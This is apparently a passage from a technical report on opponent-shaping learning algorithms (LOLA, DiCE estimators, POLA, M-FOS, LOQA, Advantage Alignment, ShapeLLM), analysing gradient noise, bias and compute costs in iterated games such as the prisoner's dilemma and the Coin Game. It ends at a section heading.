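A later test by Liu and colleagues was less favourable. They adapted a PyTorch implementation of LOLA-DiCE, separate from the code that Foerster and colleagues released, and found that this implementation had used one fixed random seed. With its default settings, the results depended heavily on the seed, so Liu and colleagues averaged over ten seeds.

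| | Foerster and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 5 | 10 |
| Rounds per game | 150 | 100 |
| Look-ahead rate η | 1 | 0.3 |
| Learner's step size δ | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Games for the opponent's step | 64 | 128 or 1,024 |
| Result | high joint return | failed with 128, succeeded with 1,024 |

The lower look-ahead rate may explain why 128 games were too few in one experiment when 64 were enough in the other. In the earlier hand calculation for two coin-tossing agents with sigmoid parameters, the look-ahead rate had to exceed about 0.28 for the learner to start rewarding cooperation when the rule includes the middle term. A rate of 0.3 is barely above that threshold, so the learner's initial push toward reciprocity is weak and a noisy estimate can easily reverse it. At a rate of 1, the estimate can be much noisier without reversing the push.

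## Why are the sampled estimates so noisy, and what reduces the noise?

LOLA's cross-derivative is noisier than a first derivative because it multiplies each reward by the scores of pairs of earlier moves, and most of those pairs had no effect on the reward.

### Noise grows with the length of the game

When the reward doesn't depend on the agents' actions, the true derivatives are zero and the whole estimate is noise. Suppose each agent has one parameter, its log-odds of cooperating, and both cooperate with probability 1/2. Each agent's score is then 1/2 when it cooperates and −1/2 when it defects. After t rounds, the reward is 1 whatever the agents did.

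The estimate of a first derivative is the sum of one agent's t scores. Each score has a variance of 1/4 and the variances add, so the sum has a standard deviation of √t/2. The estimate of the cross-derivative is the product of two such sums, one for each agent. The sums are independent and have mean zero, so the standard deviation of their product is the product of their standard deviations, t/4.

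| Rounds before the reward | Noise in a first derivative | Noise in the cross-derivative | Games needed for equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.5 times as many |
| 50 | 3.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 times as many |
| 150 | 6.1 | 37.5 | 37.5 times as many |

The last column is the squared ratio of the two noise levels, because the error of an average falls only with the square root of the number of games.

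Discounting reduces the noise because late rewards, which carry the most noise, count for less. With γ = 0.96, the noise that one reward adds to the cross-derivative peaks at about 2.3 near the 24th round and is below 0.1 by the 150th. If the constant reward arrives in every round of a 150-round game, estimating the cross-derivative takes 19 times as many games as estimating a first derivative when rewards are not discounted, and 6 times as many when they are. A γ smaller than the game's would reduce the noise further, but would undervalue the later replies that make cooperation worthwhile.

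### What a baseline removes

We can compare this noise with a real signal in a version of the IPD that has one parameter per agent. Agent 1 tosses a coin for its first move, then either copies agent 2's last move or does the opposite. Its parameter is the log-odds of copying. Agent 2's parameter is its log-odds of cooperating, which are the same in every situation. The probabilities of copying and cooperating are both 1/2, and the game is endless with γ = 0.96.

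Agent 2's own slope is −6.25, because cooperating lowers its return by a point and agent 1's replies are random. The cross-derivative of agent 2's return is 6, because cooperating would benefit agent 2 more if agent 1 copied it more often. LOLA uses this cross-derivative, and an estimate from a single game has a standard deviation of 164. With 64 games, the standard error is about 20, more than three times the true value. With the 4,000 games used in the original sampled LOLA, it is 2.6. Reducing it to 0.6, a tenth of the true value, would take about 74,000 games.

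Nearly all of this noise comes from agent 2's average payoff of −1.5 per round, which multiplies every pair of scores but contains no information about either agent's influence. A baseline subtracts this kind of expected amount from the payoff. Schulman and colleagues give the best constant baseline for a single parameter as the average payoff weighted by the squared score. When an agent chooses between two moves with equal probability, both moves have the same squared score, so the best baseline is the average payoff.

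DiCE, whose box operator equals 1 but produces scores when differentiated, includes a baseline. Foerster and colleagues add this sum over all sampled moves w to the objective:

$$\sum_w\big(1-\square(\{w\})\big)\,b_w .$$

The baseline $b_w$ can be any quantity that the move w does not influence, such as the return expected before that move. Each bracket equals zero, so the objective keeps its value. The first derivative of the sum is $-\sum_w b_w z_w$, where $z_w$ is the score of move w. This subtracts the baseline from the returns in an ordinary policy gradient. In tests on the IPD, Foerster and colleagues used the agents' value functions as the baseline and found that gradient estimates from 128 games became more accurate as the value functions improved.

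This baseline has no effect on the cross-derivative. Each box contains one move by one agent, so it depends on only that agent's parameters and its cross-derivative is zero. Putting both moves of a round into one box lets the baseline cover pairs of moves from the same round, but after 150 rounds these are only 150 of the 22,500 pairs. In the copying game, this reduces the noise only from 164 to 160.

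Mao, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *A Baseline for Any Order Gradient Estimation in Stochastic Computation Graphs*, designed a further term for second and higher derivatives. It reuses the baseline function that the agent already has, and it leaves the objective's value and first derivative unchanged. A term with these properties is easy to construct. Write $\square_{<t}$ for the box over all moves before round t and $\square_{\{t\}}$ for the box over the moves in round t, and add

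$$-\sum_t\big(1-\square_{<t}\big)\big(1-\square_{\{t\}}\big)\,b_t .$$

Both brackets evaluate to zero, so the first derivative of their product is also zero. The second derivative consists of the products of a score from round t with scores from earlier rounds, each multiplied by $-b_t$. DiCE's original baseline misses these products.

Combining the two baselines reduces the noise in the copying game from 164 to 20, so 1,100 games give the same accuracy as 74,000 did before. Adding 1.5 to every payoff would work equally well here, since adding a constant doesn't change any derivative. But a learned baseline can also adjust when expected returns differ between situations or change during training.

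Mao and colleagues report much lower variance for second derivatives, and lower variance for third and fourth derivatives too. They also tried the second-order baseline in LOLA-DiCE, so theirs is one of the few estimator studies to include opponent shaping.

*Storchastic* (2021), which describes a general framework for differentiating through random choices, gives a counterexample to an earlier any-order baseline. If two random choices depend on the same parameter but neither influences the other, the baseline misses the product of their scores. In simultaneous games, two agents' moves in the same round are such a pair. Missing only the same-round pairs would leave the noise in the copying game at 38 instead of 20, so the same accuracy would take about three and a half times as many games. Putting both moves into one box avoids this.

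### Loaded DiCE

A baseline subtracts the return that an agent expects, but the estimate still contains the randomness of all the later rounds. Ordinary policy-gradient methods reduce this noise too, by replacing sampled returns with learned predictions. The original DiCE objective cannot use such predictions because it attaches the box to individual rewards. Farquhar and colleagues rewrote it in terms of returns so that it can.

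Let $R_t$ be the discounted sum of an agent's rewards from round t onwards, measured at round t. The reward in a single round is then $r_t=R_t-\gamma R_{t+1}$. Substituting this into the DiCE objective gives

$$J=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\,\square_{\le t}\,r_t
=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\,\square_{\le t}R_t-\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t+1}\,\square_{\le t}R_{t+1}.$$

In the last sum, number the rounds one later, so that $R_{t+1}$ becomes $R_t$ and $\square_{\le t}$ becomes $\square_{<t}$. The two sums then combine into

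$$J=R_0+\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\,\big(\square_{\le t}-\square_{<t}\big)\,R_t .$$

Nothing has changed except the arrangement, so every derivative is still unbiased. But each return now follows the moves in its bracket. Given the situation and the moves in round t, what happens afterwards is independent of how the game got there. The program can therefore replace $R_t$ with its expected value for those moves, and subtract the value expected before them. The result is the advantage $A_t$:

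$$J=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\,\big(\square_{\le t}-\square_{<t}\big)\,A_t .$$

Farquhar and colleagues derived this for a single agent. The algebra is the same for two if the boxes contain both agents' moves and $A_t$ measures how good their joint move was for the agent whose return the program is differentiating. The cross-derivative is then

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^tA_t\Big[z^1_t(Z^2_{t-1})^T+Z^1_{t-1}(z^2_t)^T+z^1_t(z^2_t)^T\Big],$$

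where $z^i_t$ is again agent i's score in round t and $Z^i_{t-1}$ is the sum of its earlier scores. Each advantage multiplies only pairs that include a move from its own round. In the copying game, exact advantages reduce the noise from 20 to 12, which brings the number of games down from 1,100 to 380.

These are the standard deviations for one copying game, calculated by hand:

| Estimator | Agent 2's own slope (true value −6.25) | Cross-derivative (true value 6) |
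|---|---|---|
| No baseline | 67 | 164 |
| DiCE's original baseline | 7.1 | 164 |
| Baseline for both derivatives | 7.1 | 20 |
| Exact advantages | 1.8 | 12 |

### Accepting bias to reduce noise

A learner doesn't know its exact advantages and has to estimate them with a learned value function $\hat V$. Loaded DiCE can use any estimator that works for ordinary policy gradients. Farquhar and colleagues use generalized advantage estimation, which mixes sampled rewards with predictions:

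$$A_t=\sum_{k\ge0}(\gamma\mu)^k\big[r_{t+k}+\gamma\hat V(s_{t+k+1})-\hat V(s_{t+k})\big].$$

The mixing parameter is μ here rather than the original τ, which already has other uses in this report. At μ = 1 the predictions for later rounds cancel, leaving the sampled return minus a baseline. This estimate is unbiased even if $\hat V$ is wrong, but it is noisy. At μ = 0 the estimate uses one sampled reward and relies on $\hat V$ for the rest of the game. In LOLA, a poor value function could then distort the opponent's predicted learning step. If $\hat V$ does not reflect that agent 1 rewards cooperation, agent 2's simulated learning step will not account for it either, and agent 1 will predict more defection than it should.

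The other parameter, λ, reduces the weight of moves far in the past. Let $\ell_t$ be the sum of both moves' log-probabilities in round t. The program keeps a running total $w_t=\lambda w_{t-1}+\ell_t$ and forms the larger box from $w_t$ and the smaller one from $\lambda w_{t-1}$. First derivatives don't change, because the two boxes still differ only by the moves in round t. In the cross-derivative, a pair of moves k rounds apart gets weight λᵏ.

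In the copying game, each useful pair is a move by agent 2 and agent 1's reply one round later, so the expected estimate is 6λ. With exact advantages, lowering λ from 1 to 0.5 reduces the expected estimate from 6 to 3 and the noise from 11.7 to 1.5, which cuts the noise relative to the signal to about a quarter of what it was. The bias is harmless here because it only rescales the estimate, and original LOLA could restore the size of the shaping term by doubling the look-ahead rate. But if the reply came ten rounds later, λ = 0.5 would leave only about a thousandth of the signal.

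At λ = 0 the estimator captures none of the cross-derivative, even in the copying game, because it uses only pairs from the same round. Farquhar and colleagues compare this setting with low variance curvature (LVC), an earlier estimator for meta-learning that drops the dependence on past moves. Dropping that dependence is riskier in LOLA than in MAML, because LOLA influences the opponent's step only through the cross-derivative.

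### How well the parameters work

Farquhar and colleagues tested the estimators on small random decision problems with five states and four actions, where they could calculate the true derivatives. They measured how closely the estimates, up to third derivatives, correlated with the true values as the batch grew. Loaded DiCE converged much faster than either the original DiCE or the baseline by Mao and colleagues. LVC had low variance but was biased for second and third derivatives. They gave Loaded DiCE an exact value function, so its results here are a best case.

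To imitate a learned value function, the researchers added random errors to the true values. With batches of 512 games, each 50 steps long, a smaller μ reduced noise but increased bias in derivatives of every order. In a separate test with exact values, a smaller λ had the same effect on second and third derivatives. The trade-off wasn't perfectly regular, and the third derivative had an outlier at λ = 0.75.

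They then used Loaded DiCE in MAML to train a simulated running robot that had to adapt to a new direction or a new target speed. In the direction task, a large μ made the estimates too noisy and the robot performed poorly, while in the speed task μ mattered less. The unbiased setting λ = 1 was too noisy in both tasks. With a small but non-zero λ, the robot learned noticeably faster in the speed task, although it reached about the same final level.

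All of these experiments have a single agent. The algebra and the general trade-off also apply to two learners, but the best settings may differ. Farquhar and colleagues explain the similar final results in the speed task by citing an earlier finding that the dropped terms often become small near a local optimum. LOLA's cross-derivative can stay large near such a point, and the tandem game showed that the shaping term can persist where both agents' own gradients are zero.

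### The bias from a noisy opponent step

Setting μ and λ to 1 makes every derivative estimate unbiased, but the full LOLA-DiCE update is still biased because it evaluates a nonlinear return at a noisy prediction of the opponent's parameters.

Suppose agent 2's exact learning step would take its log-odds of cooperating to 0, but sampling error makes agent 1 predict either 2 or −2 with equal probability. The prediction is right on average, but a small increase in the log-odds raises the probability of cooperating by only 0.105 per unit at 2 or −2, compared with 0.25 per unit at 0. If agent 1 gains in proportion to agent 2's cooperation, it will underestimate the value of influencing agent 2 by more than half. Playing more games against the wrongly predicted opponent won't correct this error.

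Errors this large are realistic without a baseline. In the copying game, with a look-ahead rate of 0.3 and 128 games, the opponent's predicted log-odds have a standard error of 1.8. DiCE's original baseline reduces this to 0.19, but it doesn't affect the noise in the cross-derivative.

Liu and colleagues bound the error after K look-ahead steps. If σ is the noise in one game's gradient, N is the number of games per step and c limits how fast agent 2's gradient changes as its own parameters change, the expected error in its predicted parameters is at most

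$$\frac{(1+\eta c)^K-1}{c}\;\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt N}.$$

With ηc = 0.5, the error after five steps can be about 13 times as large as after one, because each step starts from an inaccurate position. The bias in the final gradient is at most a constant times this error. For one step and a smooth return, the bias usually shrinks faster than this bound as the batch grows, because positive and negative errors cancel to first order. The remaining bias is proportional to the variance of the prediction, η²σ²/N, so quadrupling the batch divides the bias by about four but only halves the bound.

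*One Step at a Time* (2021) studied agents in single-agent settings that tune their own learning settings by differentiating through several updates. Differentiating through more updates gave gradients with higher variance but lower bias, measured against a 40-update reference. In LOLA, the noise should also grow with more look-ahead steps, but it is less clear that the bias would fall, because a LOLA agent's simulated naive opponent drifts further from a real LOLA opponent with every step.

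### Which error matters most in LOLA?

Liu and colleagues tested this in the LOLA-DiCE experiments described earlier. They separated the value of the predicted parameters from their derivative. If A and B are two estimates of the opponent's new parameters, the program uses

$$\mathrm{sg}[A]+B-\mathrm{sg}[B].$$

This expression has the value of A and the derivative of B, so the researchers could replace the sampled prediction with an exact one while keeping the sampled cross-derivative, or replace the cross-derivative and keep the sampled prediction.

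Both replacements raised returns, but reducing noise in the second derivatives helped more. Liu and colleagues conclude that this noise is LOLA-DiCE's main problem. This agrees with the copying game, where the original baseline leaves the cross-derivative as noisy as before. They attribute the gain from a better prediction to reduced bias, but an exact prediction also removes random variation from the opponent's simulated step, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from reducing bias.

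When Liu and colleagues computed the opponent's whole learning step exactly, the correlation between the estimated and true LOLA gradients rose from about 0.7 to 1.0, but returns improved only a little further. They suggest that noise in the outer games, which evaluate the return after the step, then limited performance.

Reusing old games from a buffer of 1,024 also reduced the noise. Because earlier policies generated those games, the program multiplies each reward by the current probability of the preceding moves divided by their probability when the agents made them. Returns improved when the buffer was used for the opponent's prediction, for the second derivatives, or for both.

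Old games soon become less useful, though. Suppose both agents cooperated with probability 0.50 during a game and now cooperate with probability 0.55. The ratio of new to old probability is then 1.1 or 0.9 for each move. After 100 rounds, the product of all 200 ratios averages 1 but has a standard deviation of 2.5, so a few games dominate the estimate. Liu and colleagues therefore limit how far the old policies may differ from the current ones.

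### Should the learner differentiate an expected step or a sampled one?

All of these methods treat the opponent's exact expected gradient step as the ideal, but a real opponent learns from a finite batch of games, so its step is noisy. Vuorio and colleagues argue that a meta-learner should differentiate the step the inner learner actually takes, so they consider DiCE's second derivatives a source of bias.

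Once the games are fixed, a sampled learning step is an ordinary calculation that a program can differentiate directly. But the parameters also affect which games occur. A separate term, the sampling correction, accounts for this by multiplying the return after learning by the scores of all the moves in the games the inner learner used.

Applied to LOLA, this division puts all of the shaping into the correction, because agent 2's sampled step contains no θ¹. The correction for agent 1 is

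$$R^1_{\text{outer}}\sum_{i=1}^{N}Z^1_{(i)},$$

where $Z^1_{(i)}$ is the sum of agent 1's scores in the i-th game that agent 2 learns from, and $R^1_{\text{outer}}$ is agent 1's return in a game played afterwards. To first order in η, the expected value of this expression is the familiar shaping term, $\eta\,\nabla_{12}V^2\,\nabla_2V^1$. For small opponent steps, then, both approaches give the same average update. They can differ when the step is large and the batch is small.

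The correction gets noisier when the opponent learns from more games. For the coin-tossers at the start of this section, the sum of agent 1's scores over one 150-round game has a standard deviation of 6.1. The standard deviation rises to 49 over 64 games and 196 over 1,024. Running more outer games doesn't average this noise out, because they all share the same sum. To average it out, agent 1 would have to repeat the entire procedure with new inner batches. Vuorio and colleagues also warn that a baseline fitted to the inner games introduces bias here, because the baseline depends on the same moves as the scores.

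One experiment compared the estimators on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards. The meta-learner set one learning rate for early updates and another for later ones. From nine starting points, the corrected estimator reached the same local optimum as a reference method that measured the effect of small changes directly, while DiCE and the uncorrected estimator moved away from it. However, the corrected estimator's variance was several orders of magnitude larger than that of the simplest uncorrected one. In a gridworld where two objects periodically swapped rewards, the correction seemed to help when the meta-learner differentiated through a short series of updates, but made learning very slow over longer ones.

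These results don't carry over directly to LOLA. In the single-agent experiments, the uncorrected estimator still had a useful derivative because the learning rate appears in the update formula. In LOLA, leaving out the correction reduces the rule to LookAhead.

Liu and colleagues agree that the sampled version is the correct target for MAML when the inner learner takes sampled steps, but prefer the expected version because it is less noisy. For LOLA, they consider the right target an open question. The agents learn during a single continuing process and can't restart it to measure how one update changes everything that follows.

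## What does a LOLA update cost with neural networks, and can the cost be avoided?

With memory-one policies and exact gradients, a LOLA experiment takes minutes on an ordinary processor. Zhao and colleagues ran theirs on free machines from Google. When they moved to neural networks and sampled play, one training run in a small grid world took a day on a graphics processor (GPU). The difference comes largely from simulating games for each update and from the memory needed to differentiate through what the opponent would learn from them.

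### Simulated games

With K look-ahead steps, a LOLA-DiCE agent samples K + 1 batches of games per update, one for each look-ahead step and one for its own step. The games within a batch can run in parallel, but the look-ahead steps must run in sequence because each starts from the policy the previous one produced. *LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024) lists this among the main drawbacks of differentiating through learning steps.

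POLA, the variant that penalises changes in policy instead of changes in parameters, needs many more games per update. Its sampled version, POLA-DiCE, takes many small outer steps towards each new policy and samples new games for each one. With a single outer step and no penalties, it is the same algorithm as LOLA-DiCE. Zhao and colleagues used batches of 2,000 games, each 50 rounds long. For one update by one agent, that comes to:

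| | LOLA-DiCE | POLA-DiCE |
|---|---|---|
| Look-ahead steps | 1 | 2 |
| Batches per outer step | 2 | 3 |
| Outer steps per update | 1 | 200 |
| Simulated games | 4,000 | 1.2 million |
| Simulated rounds | 200,000 | 60 million |

Over a whole training run the gap is much smaller, because LOLA-DiCE makes many more updates. Zhao and colleagues compare the two methods after the same number of outer steps, by which point POLA-DiCE has used 1.5 times as many games.

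They also tried to use fewer games by training on the same batch repeatedly, correcting for how the policies had changed since the agents played those games. Reusing the outer games made the agents learn reciprocity much less consistently.

### The second derivative without the matrix

The cross-derivative ∇₁₂V² is a matrix with an entry for each pair of weights, one from each agent. Zhao and colleagues used recurrent networks with 64 hidden units, which carry a memory from round to round. The recurrent part alone has about 25,000 weights per network, so the matrix would have about 600 million entries and take up 2.4 gigabytes. For two language models with 2 billion weights each, it would have 4 × 10¹⁸ entries.

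As noted earlier, LOLA never has to build this matrix. It needs only the matrix's product with a vector w, the gradient of agent 1's return with respect to agent 2's parameters, which a program can compute with a shortcut that Foerster and colleagues give in *DiCE*:

$$\nabla_{12}V^2\,w=\nabla_1\big(w\cdot\nabla_2V^2\big),\qquad w\text{ held fixed.}$$

The bracket is a single number, so differentiating it costs only a small multiple of an ordinary gradient.

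In the two-round game with a = b, agent 1 gains 2 points per unit of q, so w = 2. Agent 2's slope is −1 + 1.92(a − b), so the bracket is −2 + 3.84(a − b). The bracket's derivatives with respect to a and b are +3.84 and −3.84, which are the components of the shaping term before multiplication by η.

The arithmetic in a LOLA update grows quadratically with the number of parameters if the program builds the full matrix of second derivatives, but only linearly if it uses vector products. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, reject LOLA for language models because of the quadratic growth. With vector products, the main obstacles are instead memory and the number of games.

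### Memory for every look-ahead step

Automatic differentiation works backwards from the last look-ahead step to the first. Write $\theta^2_k$ for the opponent's predicted parameters after k steps. The program starts with $g=\nabla_1V^1$ and $w=\nabla_2V^1$, both evaluated at the final prediction $\theta^2_K$. Then, for k = K − 1 down to 0, it makes two updates, both using the old w:

$$g\leftarrow g+\eta\,\nabla_{12}V^2(\theta^1,\theta^2_k)\,w,\qquad
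w\leftarrow w+\eta\,\nabla_{22}V^2(\theta^1,\theta^2_k)\,w .$$

At the end, g is the LOLA gradient. Differentiating the scalar w·∇₂V² with respect to both agents' parameters gives both products at once, so the time grows in proportion to K.

Memory use also grows with K. Backpropagation reaches the first look-ahead step last, so the program must keep the intermediate values from that step's games until then or spend time recomputing them. A 64-unit recurrent network of this kind produces roughly 300 intermediate values per move, and two agents make 200,000 moves in one batch. The program therefore stores at least 60 million numbers for each look-ahead step, while the network has about 25,000 weights. Differentiating a second time adds the intermediate values of the gradient calculation.

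Zhao and colleagues had to use smaller batches when they added look-ahead steps, which made the gradient noisier. In one Coin Game experiment, going beyond four steps did not make reciprocity more reliable, and they suspect that the smaller batches were the reason. POLA-DiCE's 200 outer steps take time but no extra memory, because the program doesn't differentiate through them.

### More players

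Zhao and colleagues wrote out POLA-DiCE for n agents but left testing it to future work. The learner simulates each opponent's learning separately, which takes K(n − 1) + 1 batches per outer step. If every agent learns this way with K = 2, the group needs 6 batches with two agents, 45 with five and 190 with ten. The number of batches grows roughly with the square of n, and each game has n players to simulate, so the number of policy evaluations grows roughly with the cube of n.

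With only one step of lookahead, all the predictions start from the same policies, so a learner could save some of this work by using one batch for all its opponents.

### A simulator and a model of the opponent

The agents can play these extra games only in a simulator. Zhao and colleagues assume that the agents know exactly how the environment works, and suggest that a learned model of the environment could replace the simulator.

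The simulated games also need the opponent's policy. If agent 1 can't read agent 2's parameters, it can fit a model to agent 2's observed moves by choosing the parameters that make those moves most likely:

$$\hat\theta^2=\arg\max_{\theta}\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(u^2_t\mid s_t).$$

Fitting a model of the opponent requires games against the real opponent. In the original LOLA experiments, Foerster and colleagues kept refitting the model to the most recent moves because the opponent was still learning. Zhao and colleagues used 200 batches of 2,000 games between updates, or 400,000 real games in addition to the simulated ones.

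### The original Coin Game result

The Coin Game, designed by Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich, is the standard test of LOLA with neural networks. A red agent and a blue agent move around a 3 × 3 grid that always contains one red or blue coin. An agent earns 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Cooperation means leaving the other agent's coins alone, which takes a sequence of moves instead of a single choice.

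Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of agents on this game ten times, with batches of 4,000. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour. LOLA agents that could read each other's parameters took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time. LOLA agents that used fitted models of each other did so about 60% of the time.

In points, the gap between 80% and 60% is large. If a fraction f of the coins go to the agent of the same colour, each coin adds on average

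$$1-2(1-f)=2f-1$$

points to the two agents' combined score. That is 0 for the naive learners, 0.6 for LOLA and 0.2 for LOLA with fitted models, so fitting a model cost the agents two thirds of the gain per coin.

Foerster and colleagues attribute the drop to redundancy in neural networks. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the behaviour, so agent 1 can't recover agent 2's actual weights from agent 2's moves. LOLA's forecast depends on those weights.

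These figures are no longer reliable evidence, because Zhao and colleagues found bugs in the original code that they say make the original results irreproducible. For example, when both agents reached a coin at the same moment, the red agent always got it. In the researchers' corrected version, both agents collect the coin. Splitting it between them had given very similar results in earlier experiments.

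### LOLA-DiCE and POLA-DiCE with neural networks

Zhao and colleagues then compared LOLA-DiCE with POLA-DiCE in the corrected Coin Game and in an IPD where agents remember every earlier round. This IPD used the cooperation factor of 1.33 from their memory-one experiments. Both methods used the same network design and low-noise version of DiCE.

| | LOLA-DiCE | POLA-DiCE |
|---|---|---|
| IPD, against a copy | sometimes reciprocates, often always defects | almost always cooperates |
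| IPD, against constant defection | not the main failure | mostly defects, close to the best possible score |
| Coin Game, against a copy | soon takes every coin, then trains unstably | close to the best cooperative score |
| Coin Game, against an agent that takes every coin | also takes every coin | also takes every coin, close to the best possible score |

POLA-DiCE agents therefore cooperate conditionally, and in both games they did so more reliably than LOLA-DiCE agents. They kept most of this advantage when they used fitted opponent models, which made little difference in the IPD and slightly reduced cooperation in the Coin Game.

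Extra computation probably doesn't explain POLA-DiCE's advantage, since it used only one and a half times as many games for the same number of outer steps. Tuning is harder to rule out. Zhao and colleagues tried eight look-ahead rates for LOLA-DiCE in each game, but none was above 0.2, whereas LOLA's successes with tabular policies mostly used rates around 1. Rates for networks and tabular policies aren't directly comparable, because each network weight affects behaviour in many situations, so a small step can change the policy a lot. In the IPD, the other rates they tried gave results similar to or worse than those from the chosen rate of 0.05.

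The experiments ran on Nvidia T4 and P100 GPUs. One Coin Game run took about 24 hours on one GPU, and one run of the IPD, a game with two possible moves, took 8 to 10 hours. Ten IPD runs of a single method therefore used 80 to 100 GPU-hours.

LOLA-DiCE failed in a corrected Coin Game where a related method succeeded. This doesn't refute the original Coin Game result, because Zhao and colleagues did more than fix the bugs. They also used shorter games, larger networks of a different type, and LOLA-DiCE instead of the hand-derived estimator.

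### M-FOS learns from whole learning histories

Later methods avoid these costs by dropping the derivative through the opponent's learning step. M-FOS treats each episode as one move in a larger game. Lu and colleagues train it by ordinary reinforcement learning to choose its policy for the next episode, with that episode's return as the reward.

M-FOS doesn't need a formula for the opponent's learning rule, but it needs to observe opponents learning from the beginning many times. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) explains that M-FOS updates only at the end of each trial, after the opponent has made a series of updates. It can use any standard training method, including evolution strategies, which try random changes to the parameters and need no gradients.

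The size of the larger game becomes a problem with neural networks. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) explains that the state M-FOS observes can consist of both agents' policy parameters, and its action is a new set of parameters for its own policy. In the memory-one IPD, the state has 10 numbers and the action has 5. With the 25,000-weight networks above, the state would have 50,000 numbers and the action 25,000. M-FOS can instead observe recent play if recent play reveals enough about the policies.

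A simplified version called SHAPER uses a single recurrent network that chooses ordinary moves in the game and keeps its memory between episodes. This memory lets it track how the opponent is changing without reading the opponent's parameters.

### LOQA predicts choices from their values

LOQA, short for Learning with Opponent Q-Learning Awareness, replaces the learning step with an assumption about how the opponent chooses. Let $Q^2(s,b)$ be the action value, the return that agent 2 can expect after making move b in situation s. LOQA assumes that agent 2 makes better moves more often, according to

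$$\hat\pi^2(b\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q^2(s,b)}}{\sum_{b'}e^{Q^2(s,b')}} .$$

These values depend on how agent 1 will reply. If agent 1 retaliates more often, defection becomes less valuable to agent 2, and the formula immediately predicts that agent 2 will defect less.

The program estimates the value of agent 2's actual move from the rewards that followed, and treats the values of the other moves as constants. Differentiating the formula then gives

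$$\nabla_1\log\hat\pi^2(b\mid s)=\big(1-\hat\pi^2(b\mid s)\big)\,\nabla_1Q^2(s,b).$$

LOQA multiplies this by agent 1's advantage and adds it to the ordinary policy gradient. LOLA needs a second derivative because it differentiates a step along agent 2's gradient, while LOQA needs only a first derivative because it differentiates agent 2's return itself. LOQA still uses DiCE to make the recorded rewards differentiable.

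In the two-round game with a = b, cooperating is worth one point less to agent 2 than defecting, so LOQA's formula gives agent 2 a 0.27 probability of cooperating. If we include how a and b affect this probability, agent 1's slopes are about +0.50 for a and −1.46 for b. As with LOLA, agent 1 learns to reward cooperation and to stop rewarding defection.

Aghajohari and colleagues trained LOQA on the standard Coin Game with an Nvidia A100 GPU. In the main text they report that training took 2 hours, compared with 8 for POLA, but in an appendix they report 15 minutes for LOQA. They then enlarged the grid, which puts coins further away and makes retaliation harder to discover by chance. All three LOQA runs met the strictest standard for reciprocity on grids up to 6 × 6, and two of the three met it at 7 × 7. No POLA or M-FOS run met it on any grid larger than 3 × 3. LOQA also reached the easier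 standards at least ten times faster.

The comparison favours LOQA somewhat. Aghajohari and colleagues chose the strictest standard knowing that LOQA scored much higher on large grids, and they ran POLA and M-FOS with their published settings on every grid. They also kept most of LOQA's settings from the small grid but increased its batch size. The difference in speed is easier to attribute to the method itself, since LOQA doesn't simulate learning steps.

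However, LOQA assumes that opponents choose moves by their value, so it mispredicts the responses of opponents that don't. Its formula also works only for a limited set of discrete moves.

### Advantage Alignment changes only the advantages

Advantage Alignment simplifies LOQA further. Duque and colleagues keep the assumption that the opponent favours better moves, but drop the denominator in LOQA's formula. What remains is the reciprocity rule described earlier, which multiplies agent 1's past advantages by agent 2's current one. Agent 1 follows an ordinary policy gradient with its advantage $A^1_t$ replaced by

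$$A^*_t=A^1_t+\beta\gamma\,S_t\,A^2_t,\qquad S_t=\gamma\,(S_{t-1}+A^1_{t-1}),$$

where β measures how strongly the opponent favours better moves. $S_t$ is a running total of agent 1's past advantages and starts at zero.

The shaping part therefore requires a few multiplications and additions per round, plus an estimate of agent 2's advantages. It doesn't need simulated learning steps, stored look-ahead games or second derivatives. It can also be used with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard training method that limits how far each update can change the policy.

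Duque and colleagues prove that the added term vanishes at a Nash equilibrium, so it doesn't push agents away from one, whereas LOLA's shaping term does in the tandem game. In the Coin Game, the method performed about as well as LOQA. Unlike LOQA, it also handles continuous actions. They also used it in a bargaining game and in Commons Harvest, a larger environment where agents can exhaust a shared resource.

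### Opponent shaping with language models

ShapeLLM, the algorithm from *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (October 2025), adapts M-FOS and SHAPER to language models. SHAPER relies on a recurrent network's memory, which transformer language models lack, so ShapeLLM puts the memory in the prompt. Before each move, the shaper receives the last round's outcome and a count of each outcome since the trial began.

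Both players were copies of Gemma 2, a model with about 2 billion parameters, stored at reduced precision. Training changed only adapters (small added matrices) and a component that estimates values. Each trial had five parallel series of five 20-round games, or 500 rounds. The opponent updated after every game, and the shaper updated only after the whole trial. All training fit on one A100 GPU.

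In the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD), where each player gets 1 point if both defect, two naive models each averaged 1.00 per round. A shaper averaged 3.96 against a naive model, which averaged 0.10. In Stag Hunt, a shaper raised both players' averages from 1.30 to 3.96. Giving a naive model the extra information without the shaper's longer training horizon didn't produce these effects. ShapeLLM therefore needs little enough compute to be used with small language models, but the games were simple and each move was a single token, the unit of text that a model produces.

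Piche and colleagues applied Advantage Alignment to language models in longer games, including one where the players exchange messages before dividing coins. Learned value estimates are often unstable for language models, so the researchers replaced them with a baseline computed from other games. The models play a group of games from the same random starting conditions, and each game's baseline is the average return of the others. This avoids sampling many alternative continuations at every turn.

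They also used adapters, so storing earlier versions of an agent as training partners takes little space. Ordinary reinforcement learning made several open models greedy in all three of their games. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment earned more in total and stopped cooperating with greedy partners. The method needs both agents' advantages during training, so one party has to see both sets of rewards, but the trained agents play without that information.

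Adapters would also make LOLA's cross-derivative much smaller, but they wouldn't solve its memory problem. Computing an adapter's gradient still requires backpropagating through most of the language model, and LOLA would have to store that calculation for every look-ahead step.

### A simulated economy, and where second derivatives remain

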